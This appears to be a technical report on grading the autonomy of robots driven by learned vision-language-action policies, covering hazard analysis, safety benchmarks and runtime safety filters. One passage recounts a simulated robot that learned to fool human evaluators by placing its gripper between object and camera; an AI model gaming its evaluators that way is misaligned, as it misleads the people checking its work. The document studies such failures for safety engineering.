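| A: programmed, with a detector | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B: planner over 20 skills | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
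| B with a code-writing planner | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C: planner over a VLA | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fixed program with a grasping network | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

### One grade or several

A single grade is easy to communicate and regulate, because regulators can attach duties to it and buyers can compare products by it. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose for software agents would also state one maximum level. *Separating Capability from Permission* also ties accountability to a level, making the organisation that delegated its authority answerable for failures at A5. Basing the grade on the highest-graded layer is also cautious, because a manufacturer can't obtain a low grade by putting a programmed planner in front of a learned motion policy.

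The last three rows of the table show the drawback of a single grade. All three robots are graded 5, but they are dangerous in different ways. An engineer who wants to know whether the arm could hit the worker can treat the code-writing version of B much like A, because both use the same programmed paths. For the grasping robot, she has to study the network, though she can ignore the planning. The single grade also gives developers little reason to program a layer. If C's manufacturer replaced the VLA with written skills and had the planner write programs that call them, the arm would become far more predictable, but the grade would stay at 5.

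Layer grades suit hazard analysis better than a single level does, since an analyst starts from a particular harm and asks which component could cause it. She would check the motion and emergency-stop columns for a collision, and the tasks and targets columns for a cracked kettle that goes back on sale. Other surveys have also found single levels too coarse. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of robots and other embodied AI in healthcare, defines five levels across perception, learning, generalisation and interaction with people, but notes that a system may not fit neatly into one. *Physical AI* allows for different levels of autonomy in different parts of the same task.

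However, four layer grades are harder to put in a regulation than a single grade, and a sales department can quote the most flattering one. They also give graders more to disagree about. But the single grade is just the highest of the four, so on its own it doesn't show how each layer was graded. It is sensible to record all four and publish them with the maximum, for example "5 (tasks 1, targets 5, motion 5, emergency stop 1)" for the grasping robot.

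### Where two careful graders could differ

For variant A, the disagreement is about the detector. Its label selects a bin, which is a level 2 decision. It also supplies the position that the arm reaches for, which is debatable as a decision. One grader may treat the position as a value passed to a function and give A a 3, the grade in the table. Another may treat it as a measurement, like a laser scanner's reading, and give A a 2. The higher grade seems better because a trained detector's errors are harder to predict than a scanner's.

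Variant B's motion grade depends on which parameters the skills accept. If the planner can specify only an item and a bin, the grade stays at 1. If it can also set a speed or grip force, it influences the movement, and the grade rises to 3. The overall grade, which is the maximum, is 4 in both cases, so reporting it alone would hide the difference.

In variant C, the planner writes free-form instructions to the VLA, which makes tasks a 5. The VLA can perform only the behaviours it learned, but this is a weak argument for a 4 because nobody wrote those behaviours down as a skill list, and engineers discover them by testing.

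C keeps its motion grade despite a stronger argument for lowering it, which is that every number a VLA sends lies within a range that programmers set for the joint. Formally, the network is then filling in values, which is level 3. The definition excludes such cases by requiring a programmer to have considered the effects of the range. A programmer can think through what happens if `place` receives any point on the bench, but nobody has considered all the combinations of the 300 joint targets in a chunk of 25 commands for two six-jointed arms. The limits on each joint still matter for safety, but they don't turn the movements into listed actions.

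Written criteria reduce such disagreements but don't eliminate them. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) had an expert and a language model judge three robot models against the same 149 criteria. The expert and the model agreed on 96.6% of the 447 decisions, but most criteria were plainly unmet, which made agreement easy. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.744, where 1 would be perfect. Both found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 met 18 criteria, but the published agreement figures imply that only 15 of these were the same. They also disagreed about OpenVLA, which needs 10 to 150 demonstrations to learn a new task. The language model counted this as adaptation from little data, while the expert thought 150 demonstrations were too many for a factory. Graders should write a reason next to each number so that the next grader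 can see where they disagree.

### Care robots that talk freely and move little

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes care robots that tend to have different levels of autonomy on different layers, which supports treating the layers separately. Most of these robots are small humanoids or tabletop figures, such as Pepper and NAO. Developers usually add a language model as a conversation module and leave the existing action and control software largely unchanged. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the robots have "relatively high conversational autonomy but limited grounded or physical autonomy".

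The review gives three examples of physical assistance, including a robot that feeds people and one that guides rehabilitation exercises. In these systems, the language model interprets a request or adjusts to the user's preferences, and the robot carries out a constrained action. Qiu and colleagues found no care robot that continuously perceives its surroundings, infers the user's state and produces new physical behaviour in response.

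This type of companion robot needs an extra column for speech in the layer grades. It would get a 5 for speech, since nobody listed its sentences in advance, and a 1 for motion if its gestures are scripted. Its single grade would then be 5, the same as for variant C with its two free-moving arms. Speech can do harm in a hospital, for instance through wrong medical advice, and one team restricted its robot's answers to approved hospital sources for that reason. But the precautions against bad advice have almost nothing in common with those for a moving arm.

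This evidence shows a pattern but can't support a percentage, because it comes from a Perspective, a narrative overview. Qiu and colleagues give no search method, selection criteria or total number of systems, and their table of the roles that models play cites 17 works as examples. The gap may also partly reflect which robots care researchers choose, since a tabletop companion has few movements to hand over to a model.

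Even the conversational autonomy may be lower than it looks. Qiu and colleagues warn that many of the works are simulations, audio-only systems or designs on paper, and that some use a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a hidden person performs functions the robot seems to perform itself. A grader would have to list that person as an operator. One coaching robot's model was allowed to converse freely, but a programmed fallback response took over for 47% of logged user intents because the system's confidence in classifying them was too low.

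The grasping network is the opposite case, with open motion and closed tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a survey that similarly classified 2,343 systems by where foundation models make decisions, whether in organising tasks, generating motion or improving the system. None of the four layers covers improving the system. If a robot can add skills to its own library, as Voyager does, the grader should add a row for that decision, since it can change the grades in every other row.

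Salimpour and colleagues likewise expect complex systems to span several of their classes, for instance by using one model for conversation with the user, another for coordination and a third for moving the robot. They add that most published systems still focus on a single approach because the field is immature.

### Scales for capability and task difficulty

Graders will meet other robot levels in papers and sales material, and many of them don't measure authority. The clearest example of a capability measure comes from Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, who defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals $G$ under a set of uncertainties $U$ if it achieves all the goals without outside intervention. With $m$ as a measure of each set, its level is

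$$L = m(G) \times m(U).$$

An airport train on fixed rails faces few surprises, so it has a lower level of autonomy than a car that could make the same trip through city traffic. Antsaklis deliberately leaves out how a system reaches its goals, so replacing a hand-written controller with a learned policy that handled the same goals and uncertainties would not change $L$, even though control authority would pass from the programmer to the network.

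Wang and Sun also grade robots by capability. Their five levels of embodied artificial general intelligence depend on which senses a robot can use, how human-like its cognition is, how fast it responds and how widely it generalises. At L1, the lowest level, a robot completes a single kind of task. At L2 it breaks an instruction into steps but can't go beyond predefined tasks and skill libraries. L3 robots handle quite different categories of task, L4 robots handle open-ended ones, and L5 robots can meet a wide range of everyday human needs. GraspVLA is at L1, despite its control over motion. In May 2025, Wang and Sun judged the whole field to be between L1 and L2, an assessment that predates π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2. They require a robot's body to be robust from L1 but add safety only at L5, so a robot at a low level isn't necessarily safe to stand next to.

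Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide robots by the difficulty of the work and whether it is commercially viable. Their levels run from scripted motion at Level 0, through picking and placing, moving around open sites and low-skill manipulation, to delicate, force-dependent tasks at Level 4. Hotz (2025), in *From Rigid Automation to Physical AI*, a position paper from the robot software company Wandelbots, comes closer to grading authority. Level 0 uses fixed rules, and Level 1 adds learned perception. Level 2 describes how the code is written, with AI helping developers, so the programmer still holds the authority if an engineer checks and fixes that code before the robot runs. Level 3 covers learned motion (3.1) and a planner that chains verified skills (3.2). A robot can have either without the other, although the numbering suggests a progression.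 Both scales illustrate how companies talk about autonomy and are not evidence about how robots behave.

The next table uses the published definitions of four of these scales to place the example robots. The scales' creators did not make these placements. The placements for Knuhtsen and colleagues are based on the assumption that each variant can handle the full range of returned goods.

| Scale | What it measures | A | B | C | Grasping robot |
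|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Sun | Capability | L1 | L2 | L2 | L1 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Task difficulty | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hotz | Mostly authority | 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 and 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Salimpour and colleagues | How the model connects to the robot | Outside the scheme | Orchestration | Orchestration and direct | Direct |

The three variants do the same job, so they share a level of task difficulty even though a different party controls the arm in C. B and C share a capability level for a similar reason. Salimpour and colleagues don't rank their classes, but a grader can learn more about authority from them than from the capability levels, because each class describes what the model outputs. In "orchestration", the model assigns work to skills or other agents. In "direct" integration, it produces the robot's actions itself or serves as a component such as perception. In "protocol",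 it translates a request into a command, and in "interface", it calls tools in a loop and talks to the user. Some graders would put B in "interface".

Autonomy scales for software also mix these measures. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale that assigns higher autonomy levels to more general models.

### Readiness for industrial use

Kube and colleagues assess readiness instead. They derived 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots and applied them to 324 models that can manipulate objects. The criteria fall into eleven groups, including adaptability, safety and compliance, real-time performance, and cost. The language model GPT-5.1 checked each paper against one criterion at a time and answered yes or no, making 48,276 decisions in total. Each manipulation model's score is the share of criteria that its paper meets.

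Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored highest, at 0.12, and the next four models scored 0.11. It did best on adaptability, meeting 44% of the criteria, but met none for precision, real-time performance or cost-effective integration. Only 3.4% of the papers met even one criterion for safety and compliance. For the criterion on reactive, real-time safety, the language model found relevant text in 81% of the papers but rated one paper in 324 as meeting it.

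These scores are probably too low. Kube and colleagues told the language model to answer no whenever a paper lacked clear support, and it missed 22.6% of the criteria that an expert considered fulfilled. It wrongly marked a criterion as fulfilled in only 1.9% of the cases where the expert said no. This check covered three papers, so the error rates for the other 321 could be different. The scores also reflect only published work, and a manufacturer may do safety engineering that never appears in a paper about its model.

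A readiness score can't be used as an autonomy level, because a model with a low score can still have a lot of authority. OpenVLA, for example, sets every motion of its arm but met only 7% of the readiness criteria and none of those for safety and compliance.

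## Finding the actions that no programmer listed

A listed action is one that a programmer wrote down in advance as something the robot may do. Variant B's planner has 20 programmed skills. If the returns bench receives 15 kinds of object, and each call combines one skill with one kind of object, the planner can make 20 × 15 = 300 calls. An engineer who spends five minutes on each can review them all in 25 hours. She might forbid turning over an open bottle of drain cleaner and allow most of the rest.

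She can't do this for a policy that outputs motions. RT-2 is an easy case to count because it picks every number from a fixed set. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, describe its commands: three numbers shift the hand, three rotate it and one sets the gripper, and each takes one of 256 values. Leaving aside a separate signal that ends the task, the number of possible commands at every step is

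$$256^7 = 2^{56} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{16}.$$

Reviewing every possible command at one a second would take about 2.3 billion years. The largest version of RT-2 sends up to three commands a second, so a ten-second pick has more than $10^{505}$ possible command sequences.

This count exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because neighbouring values produce almost the same motion and a trained policy will use only a tiny share of the commands, though nobody can say beforehand which ones. RT-2's developers restrict it to valid action tokens when it controls a robot, so the arm can always execute the output. But all $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ commands are valid by that standard, including those that drive the hand into the table.

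The figure of 300, however, understates the complexity of variant B, because just five calls in a row allow about 2.4 trillion sequences. A reviewer who checks each call separately would see that picking up a kettle and driving to the rack are both harmless, but would miss the danger of driving to the rack while the kettle's cord is caught in the crate.

### Five kinds of unlisted action

Unlisted actions can arise in at least five ways. The working list below is not an established classification, and one incident can fit several categories.

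A policy may find a new motion within a known task. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 in a simulator on demonstrations that curve around obstacles on a table. When they removed the obstacles, a situation absent from the training data, the arm took a direct path to its target. This was an improvement, but not all the new motions were. Some of the policies they tested halted for no good reason, swung back and forth, or steered the arm into a position from which it couldn't continue.

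A robot may also combine known skills in a new order. Khan and colleagues describe how SayCan cleans up a spill using only steps from its list of skills, in a sequence that no programmer wrote. π0.7 did something similar without a skill list when it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task missing from its training. Ai and colleagues explain that a person can talk the robot through such a task one step at a time. The developers can then train a high-level policy on these instructions so that the robot does the task without that person's help.

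When a language model writes a robot's code, it can combine listed functions into a program that no programmer listed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites Code as Policies as an early demonstration that a language model's reasoning could produce robot programs. A loop that repeats `grasp("glass")` until it succeeds uses only a listed function, but it could squeeze a cracked glass twenty times. An engineer can read the program, but only after the model has written it.

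Training by trial and error can produce shortcuts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgements of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera instead, because the evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp. A robot that learns from camera-based success checks can go wrong in the same way. Trial and error can also teach a robot useful recoveries. Ai and colleagues credit the flawed episodes in π0.7's training data with making the model more robust.

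Finally, a robot can do harm by obeying an ordinary instruction in the wrong context. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes "Place the phone onto the cooktop" among its test scenarios because the phone may catch fire. Reviewing the robot's motion would not reveal the danger, since the same familiar pick-and-place motion is safe when the target is a tray.

### How new the behaviour is

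Developers usually look for unlisted behaviour because they want more of it. They call it generalisation and measure it by giving a robot objects, instructions or rooms that were not in its training.

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials of RT-2 and several other policies. The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen for 17 months. On more than 200 tasks with familiar instructions, RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor, RT-1. On more than 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings, it succeeded about twice as often. On instructions that required knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to the person with glasses or an apple to the number 3, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. A variant that wrote a short plan before acting picked a rock as an improvised hammer.

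Brohan and colleagues state that the web data gave the robot no physical skills beyond those in the robot data. RT-2 applied motions it already had to new objects and destinations. That freedom is still significant for a hazard analyst, because a familiar placing motion becomes dangerous if the destination is a stove.

The results for π0.5 show a similar pattern. Cui and colleagues trained it on their simulator's basic tasks, then tested it on versions excluded from that training. The table gives its success rates. A success means completing the task without breaking any safety constraint.

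| What differed from training | Basic version | Held-out version |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the object to grasp | 78.7% | 35.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| Shape of the obstacles on the table | 58.0% | 56.7% |
| Human hand and the object it holds | 55.3% | 51.3% |

New wording made almost no difference, but turning the object so that the hand had to approach from another angle cut the success rate by more than half. The held-out conditions were absent from this round of training, though some may have occurred in the much larger data π0.5 first learned from. That earlier learning was not enough for the simulator. Without the extra training, the model succeeded in 0.7% of simulated trials and collided with something in 75.7%.

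Ai and colleagues tested π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 in four real kitchens and two real bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They gave the robots sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up and wiping spills. π0.7 followed the instructions considerably more often than the two older models.

π0.7's shirt folding comes closer to a new motion. The robot had two industrial UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than most of the arms in the training data, and nobody had trained it to fold laundry. The arms also stood at the sides of the table, so they had to approach the cloth differently. The model matched the first attempts of expert operators controlling the same robot remotely. But other robots in the training data had folded shirts, so the new part was how to fold them with these arms.

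It is hard to say how much of this is invention. Ai and colleagues admit that their data are so broad that they generally can't quantify how new an instruction is. They therefore wrote deliberately odd instructions, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", and π0.7 handled these better than earlier models. It improved further with its generated goal pictures, which draw on web data. The evidence for new meanings and new combinations is good, but the evidence for new movements is thin and comes mostly from developers testing their own models. Most of the results are consistent with interpolation, in which a policy produces something between the examples it has seen.

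Interpolation can be dangerous too. If half the demonstrators reached past a bottle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averaged the two paths would knock the bottle over, even though every demonstration was safe. Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on varied data leads to this kind of averaging, which π0.7's speed and quality labels are partly meant to prevent. For a hazard analyst, it therefore matters more whether anyone has considered a motion's effects than whether the motion is inventive.

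### When competent robots do harmful things

Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate what a policy can do from what it should do. It contains 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, including fire, electricity, privacy and damage to property. Each scenario is paired with a harmless version that has the same layout and a similar motion. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the harmless version and on a cooktop in the risky one. If a policy fails at both tasks, it may have avoided the harm only because it lacks the skill. If it completes both, it has the skill but does not avoid the harmful action.

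Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, all of harmless tasks, then tested them in simulation on ten pairs. Because a robot can do nearly all of a harmful act and then drop the object, they also recorded whether it reached a critical position from which harm was imminent, such as holding a fork at the socket. The table gives averages over the ten pairs. Chen and colleagues published the averages for VLA-Adapter and π0, and the other two rows were calculated from their results for each task.

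| Model | Completed the harmless task | Completed the harmful task | Reached the critical position in the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The harmful version succeeded 82% to 91% as often as the harmless one, depending on the model. Harmful completions also rose during training as the policies got better at the harmless tasks. OpenVLA-OFT has the best safety figure in the table only because it fails at almost every task.

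The pattern held on a real Franka Panda arm running π0, with 100 trials per instruction. The robot completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. In the worst case, it handed something dangerous to a "baby", represented by a soft mannequin, in 82% of trials, compared with 89% for harmless handovers.

These figures don't show that the policies detected the danger and acted anyway. The twins differ in the wording of the instruction as well as in the object or its destination, and a policy trained only on completed tasks has no examples of declining one. Chen and colleagues suspect that learning to act suppresses safety knowledge already present in the underlying vision-language model. They had a vision-language model judge the scenes, and it identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away valuables. That model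 was separate from π0, so its score is weak evidence about the safety knowledge in π0.

Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations of refusal, in which the arm starts toward the objects and then returns to its resting position. With these in the training data, π0 completed only 0.4% of the harmful tasks on the real arm, and its success on harmless tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, its completion rate for harmful tasks fell from 33% to 4%. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, which suggests that the policy had learned to react to surface features.

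Cui and colleagues' benchmark is mainly about collisions. It has 75 tasks, and they tested eight VLAs on the 60 that involve movement. These cover grasping, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and moving around a hand that holds an object. Any violation of a safety constraint ends the trial as a failure. π0.5 did best overall, and the original OpenVLA failed almost everywhere.

On tasks with unfamiliar hands and held objects, π0.5 collided less often with more training, in 12.7% of trials after 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% after 500. Its success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%, and most of its failures involved no collision. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0% of trials and never collided.

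The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether competence brings safety because their demonstrations differ. In Cui and colleagues' demonstrations, the arm avoids obstacles, so a policy that copies them well also learns to avoid obstacles. When they trained π0.5 on demonstrations without obstacles, it collided in 60.3% of trials. Chen and colleagues' harmless demonstrations contain no refusals, and the policies didn't refuse. A grader should check whether the demonstrations include the safe behaviour, such as the arm waiting while the worker reaches into the crate.

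Cui and colleagues also showed two models that could serve as planners a set of still images, each with an instruction, and asked whether the instruction was safe. RoboBrain2.0 rejected 40% of instructions that hid a physical danger and 20% of those whose danger depended on a subtle detail of the scene. RynnBrain-CoP rejected 72% of the first kind and 36% of the second. Hostile instructions can also lead to unsafe acts.

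Simulation leaves out much of what matters at a real bench, including the contact forces, soft materials, friction, hardware delays, reflections, motion blur and human unpredictability that Cui and colleagues list. Their simulated hands move along straight lines or circles, while a real worker may snatch back a parcel. The real-arm trials of Chen and colleagues fill part of this gap, but they used a disconnected power strip, an unlit cigarette and the mannequin in place of a person. Neither benchmark can give an accident rate for a workplace.

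### Searching backwards from the harm

Since nobody can list a policy's actions, an analyst can list the harms and work backwards. Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works this way, treating an accident as a failure to keep a system under control rather than as a chain of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives its five steps. For variant C, whose planner sends instructions to a VLA, they could go as follows.

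1. Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. The losses might be an injured worker, broken goods and a faulty product back on sale. One hazard is an arm moving fast near a person.
2. Draw the control structure, with every command and the feedback that each controller receives. The decision table contains most of this already.
3. For each command, look for situations in which it would cause a hazard.
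4. Work out why that might happen.
5. Write a constraint that prevents it.

For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives the same four questions for every command: could harm follow if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon? Variant C has five main commands: the operator's order, her emergency stop, the planner's instruction, the VLA's joint targets and the scanner's power cut. There are therefore 20 questions for each hazard. The next table covers three of the commands, with entries worked out for the invented robot.

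| Command | Missing | Given | Wrong time or order | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's instruction | No order to wait when the worker leans over the crate | "Restock the kettle", although it is cracked | "Pick up the next item" while the hand still holds a glass | "Press the item down" continues after the bin is full |
| VLA's joint targets | No lift at the crate's edge, so the arm drags the crate toward the worker | A path through the worker's side of the bench | The gripper opens before the kettle is over the bin | The gripper keeps closing after it touches a glass |
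| Scanner's power cut | The worker reaches in above the scanner's beam | The gripper loses force and drops a heavy item on her foot | The cut comes after the arm has reached her hand | Power returns while her hand is still in the crate |

The dropped item shows that stopping is also an action. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains a robot to stop a prohibited task without dropping the bottle in its gripper. It also notes that tests that start at the beginning of a task can miss later stages, because a policy that stops early never reaches them. An analyst should therefore consider each command with the gripper empty, with it full, and during a handover.

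In the dropped-item case, nothing is broken. The scanner detects the worker, the power goes off as designed, and the gripper opens because it has no power. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a medical robot to find this kind of unsafe interaction between parts that work correctly. Inspecting each part separately could easily miss it.

STPA doesn't require a list of the policy's actions because each entry describes a class of commands by their effect. "A path through the worker's side of the bench" covers every sequence of joint targets that takes the arm there, whether the VLA copied it, averaged it from two demonstrations or found it by trial and error. The constraint covers the same class by requiring the arm to stay out of that area while the worker is there. A separate component can enforce this constraint without any information about the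 network. The analyst also doesn't need to know how the policy usually behaves, because the analysis assumes the worst case.

A learned policy makes the fourth step harder because there is no written rule to trace. The analyst can use the five kinds of unlisted action as prompts. For the path through the worker's side, the analyst might ask what the VLA would do if someone moved a stack of bins that normally blocks the way. It might take the direct route, as π0.5 did when its obstacles disappeared, and that route now leads past the worker's elbow. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to a software system, found language models effective at working through the checklist questions when people reviewed the results.

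The method doesn't estimate how often an unsafe command will occur, so analysts can't tell from it whether the arm will cross into the worker's side of the bench every day or never. It also depends on a complete control diagram. If the manufacturer can replace the VLA's weights overnight and nobody drew that connection, none of the method's questions will cover a bad update. And someone still has to imagine the situations in which each command on the diagram would do harm.

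Losses that nobody named are the hardest to notice. Suppose a customer returns a handbag with her wallet still inside, and the robot sends the worn-out bag to recycling. The analysis above would miss this loss because no one is hurt, no goods are broken and nothing faulty goes back on sale. Adding "a customer's belongings are lost" to the first step means asking 20 more questions, and the one about giving the planner's instruction would probably reveal the problem.

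## Limiting what the learned policy can command

Programmers can't write a constraint such as "stay out of the worker's side of the bench" into the weights of variant C's VLA, but they can enforce it in a separate component between the network and the motors. The VLA still determines the path, while the programmers decide which commands may reach the joints. This approach, called runtime assurance, keeps an unverified controller within verified limits while it runs. The decision table needs an extra row, "limits on motion", because programmers can control the limits even when a learned policy controls the path.

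### Fixed caps on speed, force and space

The simplest limit is a constant. Variant C's programmers might cap the hand's speed at 0.25 metres per second, cap the gripper's force, and reject any joint target that would take the hand past the middle of the bench. The robot's controller then cuts back every command that exceeds a cap, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

Slowing the hand from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s halves the worst-case distance it travels before a new instruction takes effect, from about 37 centimetres to 18, and cuts its kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, to a quarter. To enforce the lower speed, the controller needs only its joint sensors and correct measurements of the arm, not a working camera.

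However, a constant limit has to be set for the worst case. The arm would have to move slowly even during a night shift with nobody in the building, and a grip gentle enough for a wine glass may be too weak for a heavy kettle. The policy can also still command anything below the limit, so a slow arm can still trap a hand against the edge of the crate. Limits that depend on the situation avoid some of these problems, but they require more information.

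### Simplex: a verified fallback takes over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, puts two controllers in one robot. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, explain its parts. A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally drives the robot and comes with no guarantee. A high-assurance controller, simple enough for engineers to analyse, serves as the fallback. Before each command, a monitor predicts the state $x'$ to which the learned policy would take the robot, and checks whether the fallback could still recover from there:

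$$u = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{learned}}(x) & \text{if } x' \in S \text{ and } t \ge t_0 + T_d \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$S$ is the set of states from which the fallback brings the robot back without breaking a safety constraint. Under the second condition, once the fallback takes over at time $t_0$, it keeps control for at least the dwell time $T_d$, because switching rapidly between controllers can destabilise a robot even if each controller is stable by itself.

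Suppose variant C's fallback is a programmed routine that slows the hand at 2 m/s² and keeps the gripper closed, so that nothing falls on the worker's foot. From 0.5 m/s, the hand needs $v^2/2a = 6.25$ centimetres to stop. It covers another centimetre between one command and the next, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the hand is at least 7.25 centimetres from the worker's side. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rule uses the predicted state, since a monitor that switched only after the hand crossed the line would always be too late.

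In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested a Simplex controller on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its planned path. To calculate $S$ in advance, software divided the possible positions and headings into cells and, for each cell, computed all the states the robot could pass through under the fallback. If all these states were within a metre of the path and the robot ended up close to it, the cell went into $S$. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While the robot is driving, the monitor only has to look up whether the predicted state is in $S$ for the curvature of the path ahead. Over 81,749 decisions, this check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

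The researchers then made the main controller steer the wrong way. In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation of $S$, predicting one control period ahead was enough, and the robot strayed at most 0.98 metres in thousands of runs. The physical robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres with the same one-step prediction. The proof applied to the equations, which left out wheel slip and motor delays, among other things, so the robot did not follow them closely enough. Predicting ten steps ahead still failed with one of the fallback arrangements, and only predicting 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in all the tests on circular paths.

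For their last experiment, Jäger and colleagues replaced the faulty controller with a neural network trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of a person driving. They set the prediction horizon to 12 steps. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from its path. Excluding the start and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path triggered the fallback, it took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. They did no comparison run without the monitor, so how far the network would have strayed by itself is unknown. The limit also applies to distance from a path, so it does not protect a pedestrian standing on that path.

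*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that contain large pretrained models. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment of this kind. A Simplex layer would be much harder to apply to variant C than to the delivery robot, whose recovery depends on only two numbers, its sideways error and its heading. Variant C's two six-jointed arms have twelve joint angles, and the layer would also have to account for the kettle.

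### Control barrier functions: the smallest safe correction

Simplex takes the whole command away from the learned policy. A safety filter based on a control barrier function lets the policy keep control and changes its command as little as possible. The programmer chooses a measure $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For each command $u_{\text{VLA}}$, the filter solves

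$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The condition limits how fast the safety margin $h$ may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but not at all at the boundary, where $h$ is zero. If the policy always shrinks the margin as fast as the condition allows, then $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it.

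Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person. Let $h = d - 0.3$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres, and let $\alpha = 2$ per second. At a distance of 0.5 metres, $h$ is 0.2, so the distance may shrink by at most $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ metres per second. If the person is standing still, the filter leaves a command to approach at 0.3 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 0.7 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The speed limit falls as the robot approaches, so after one second of moving at the limit, the robot is still 0.327 metres away.

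If the person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, her speed alone is four times the allowed closing speed of 0.4 m/s. With $v$ as the robot's speed toward her, the condition becomes $-v - 1.6 \ge -0.4$, so $v$ can be at most $-1.2$, which means the robot has to back away at 1.2 m/s or faster.

| Distance | Robot's speed limit, person standing | Robot's speed limit, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
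| 1.1 m | 1.6 m/s toward her | Must not approach |
| 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s toward her | Must retreat at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s toward her | Must retreat at 1.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | Must not approach | Must retreat at 1.6 m/s |

Many robots can't do this. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *VLPSA*, a study of a filter for VLAs, that avoiding a fast obstacle can require more speed than the arm has. Suppose the arm can retreat at only 0.25 m/s. The distance between the person and the arm then shrinks by 1.35 metres every second, so the person is inside the 0.3-metre limit after 0.15 seconds and touches the arm after 0.37. The filter's optimisation has no solution, and the robot does whatever the programmer arranged for that case. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), the robot executes the policy's original command and logs the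 event. That may be acceptable in an experiment with bottles, but near a person it would remove the protection when she needs it.

No choice of $\alpha$ solves the problem, because a person who keeps walking will catch a slower robot. The programmer can only guarantee something weaker, such as that the arm will be still by the time she reaches it. An arm that moves toward her at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs a quarter of a second to stop. In that time she walks 40 centimetres and the hand travels about 6, so braking has to begin while they are at least 46 centimetres apart, plus an allowance for sensing delays. A filter that applies this rule has become a Simplex monitor with braking as its fallback.

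### What the devices achieved around VLAs

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates the object, depth cameras supply points on its surface, and the software fits an ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and $h$ is the distance between the two. The researchers tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, their set of 32 simulated scenarios in which household objects stand near the target or in the arm's path.

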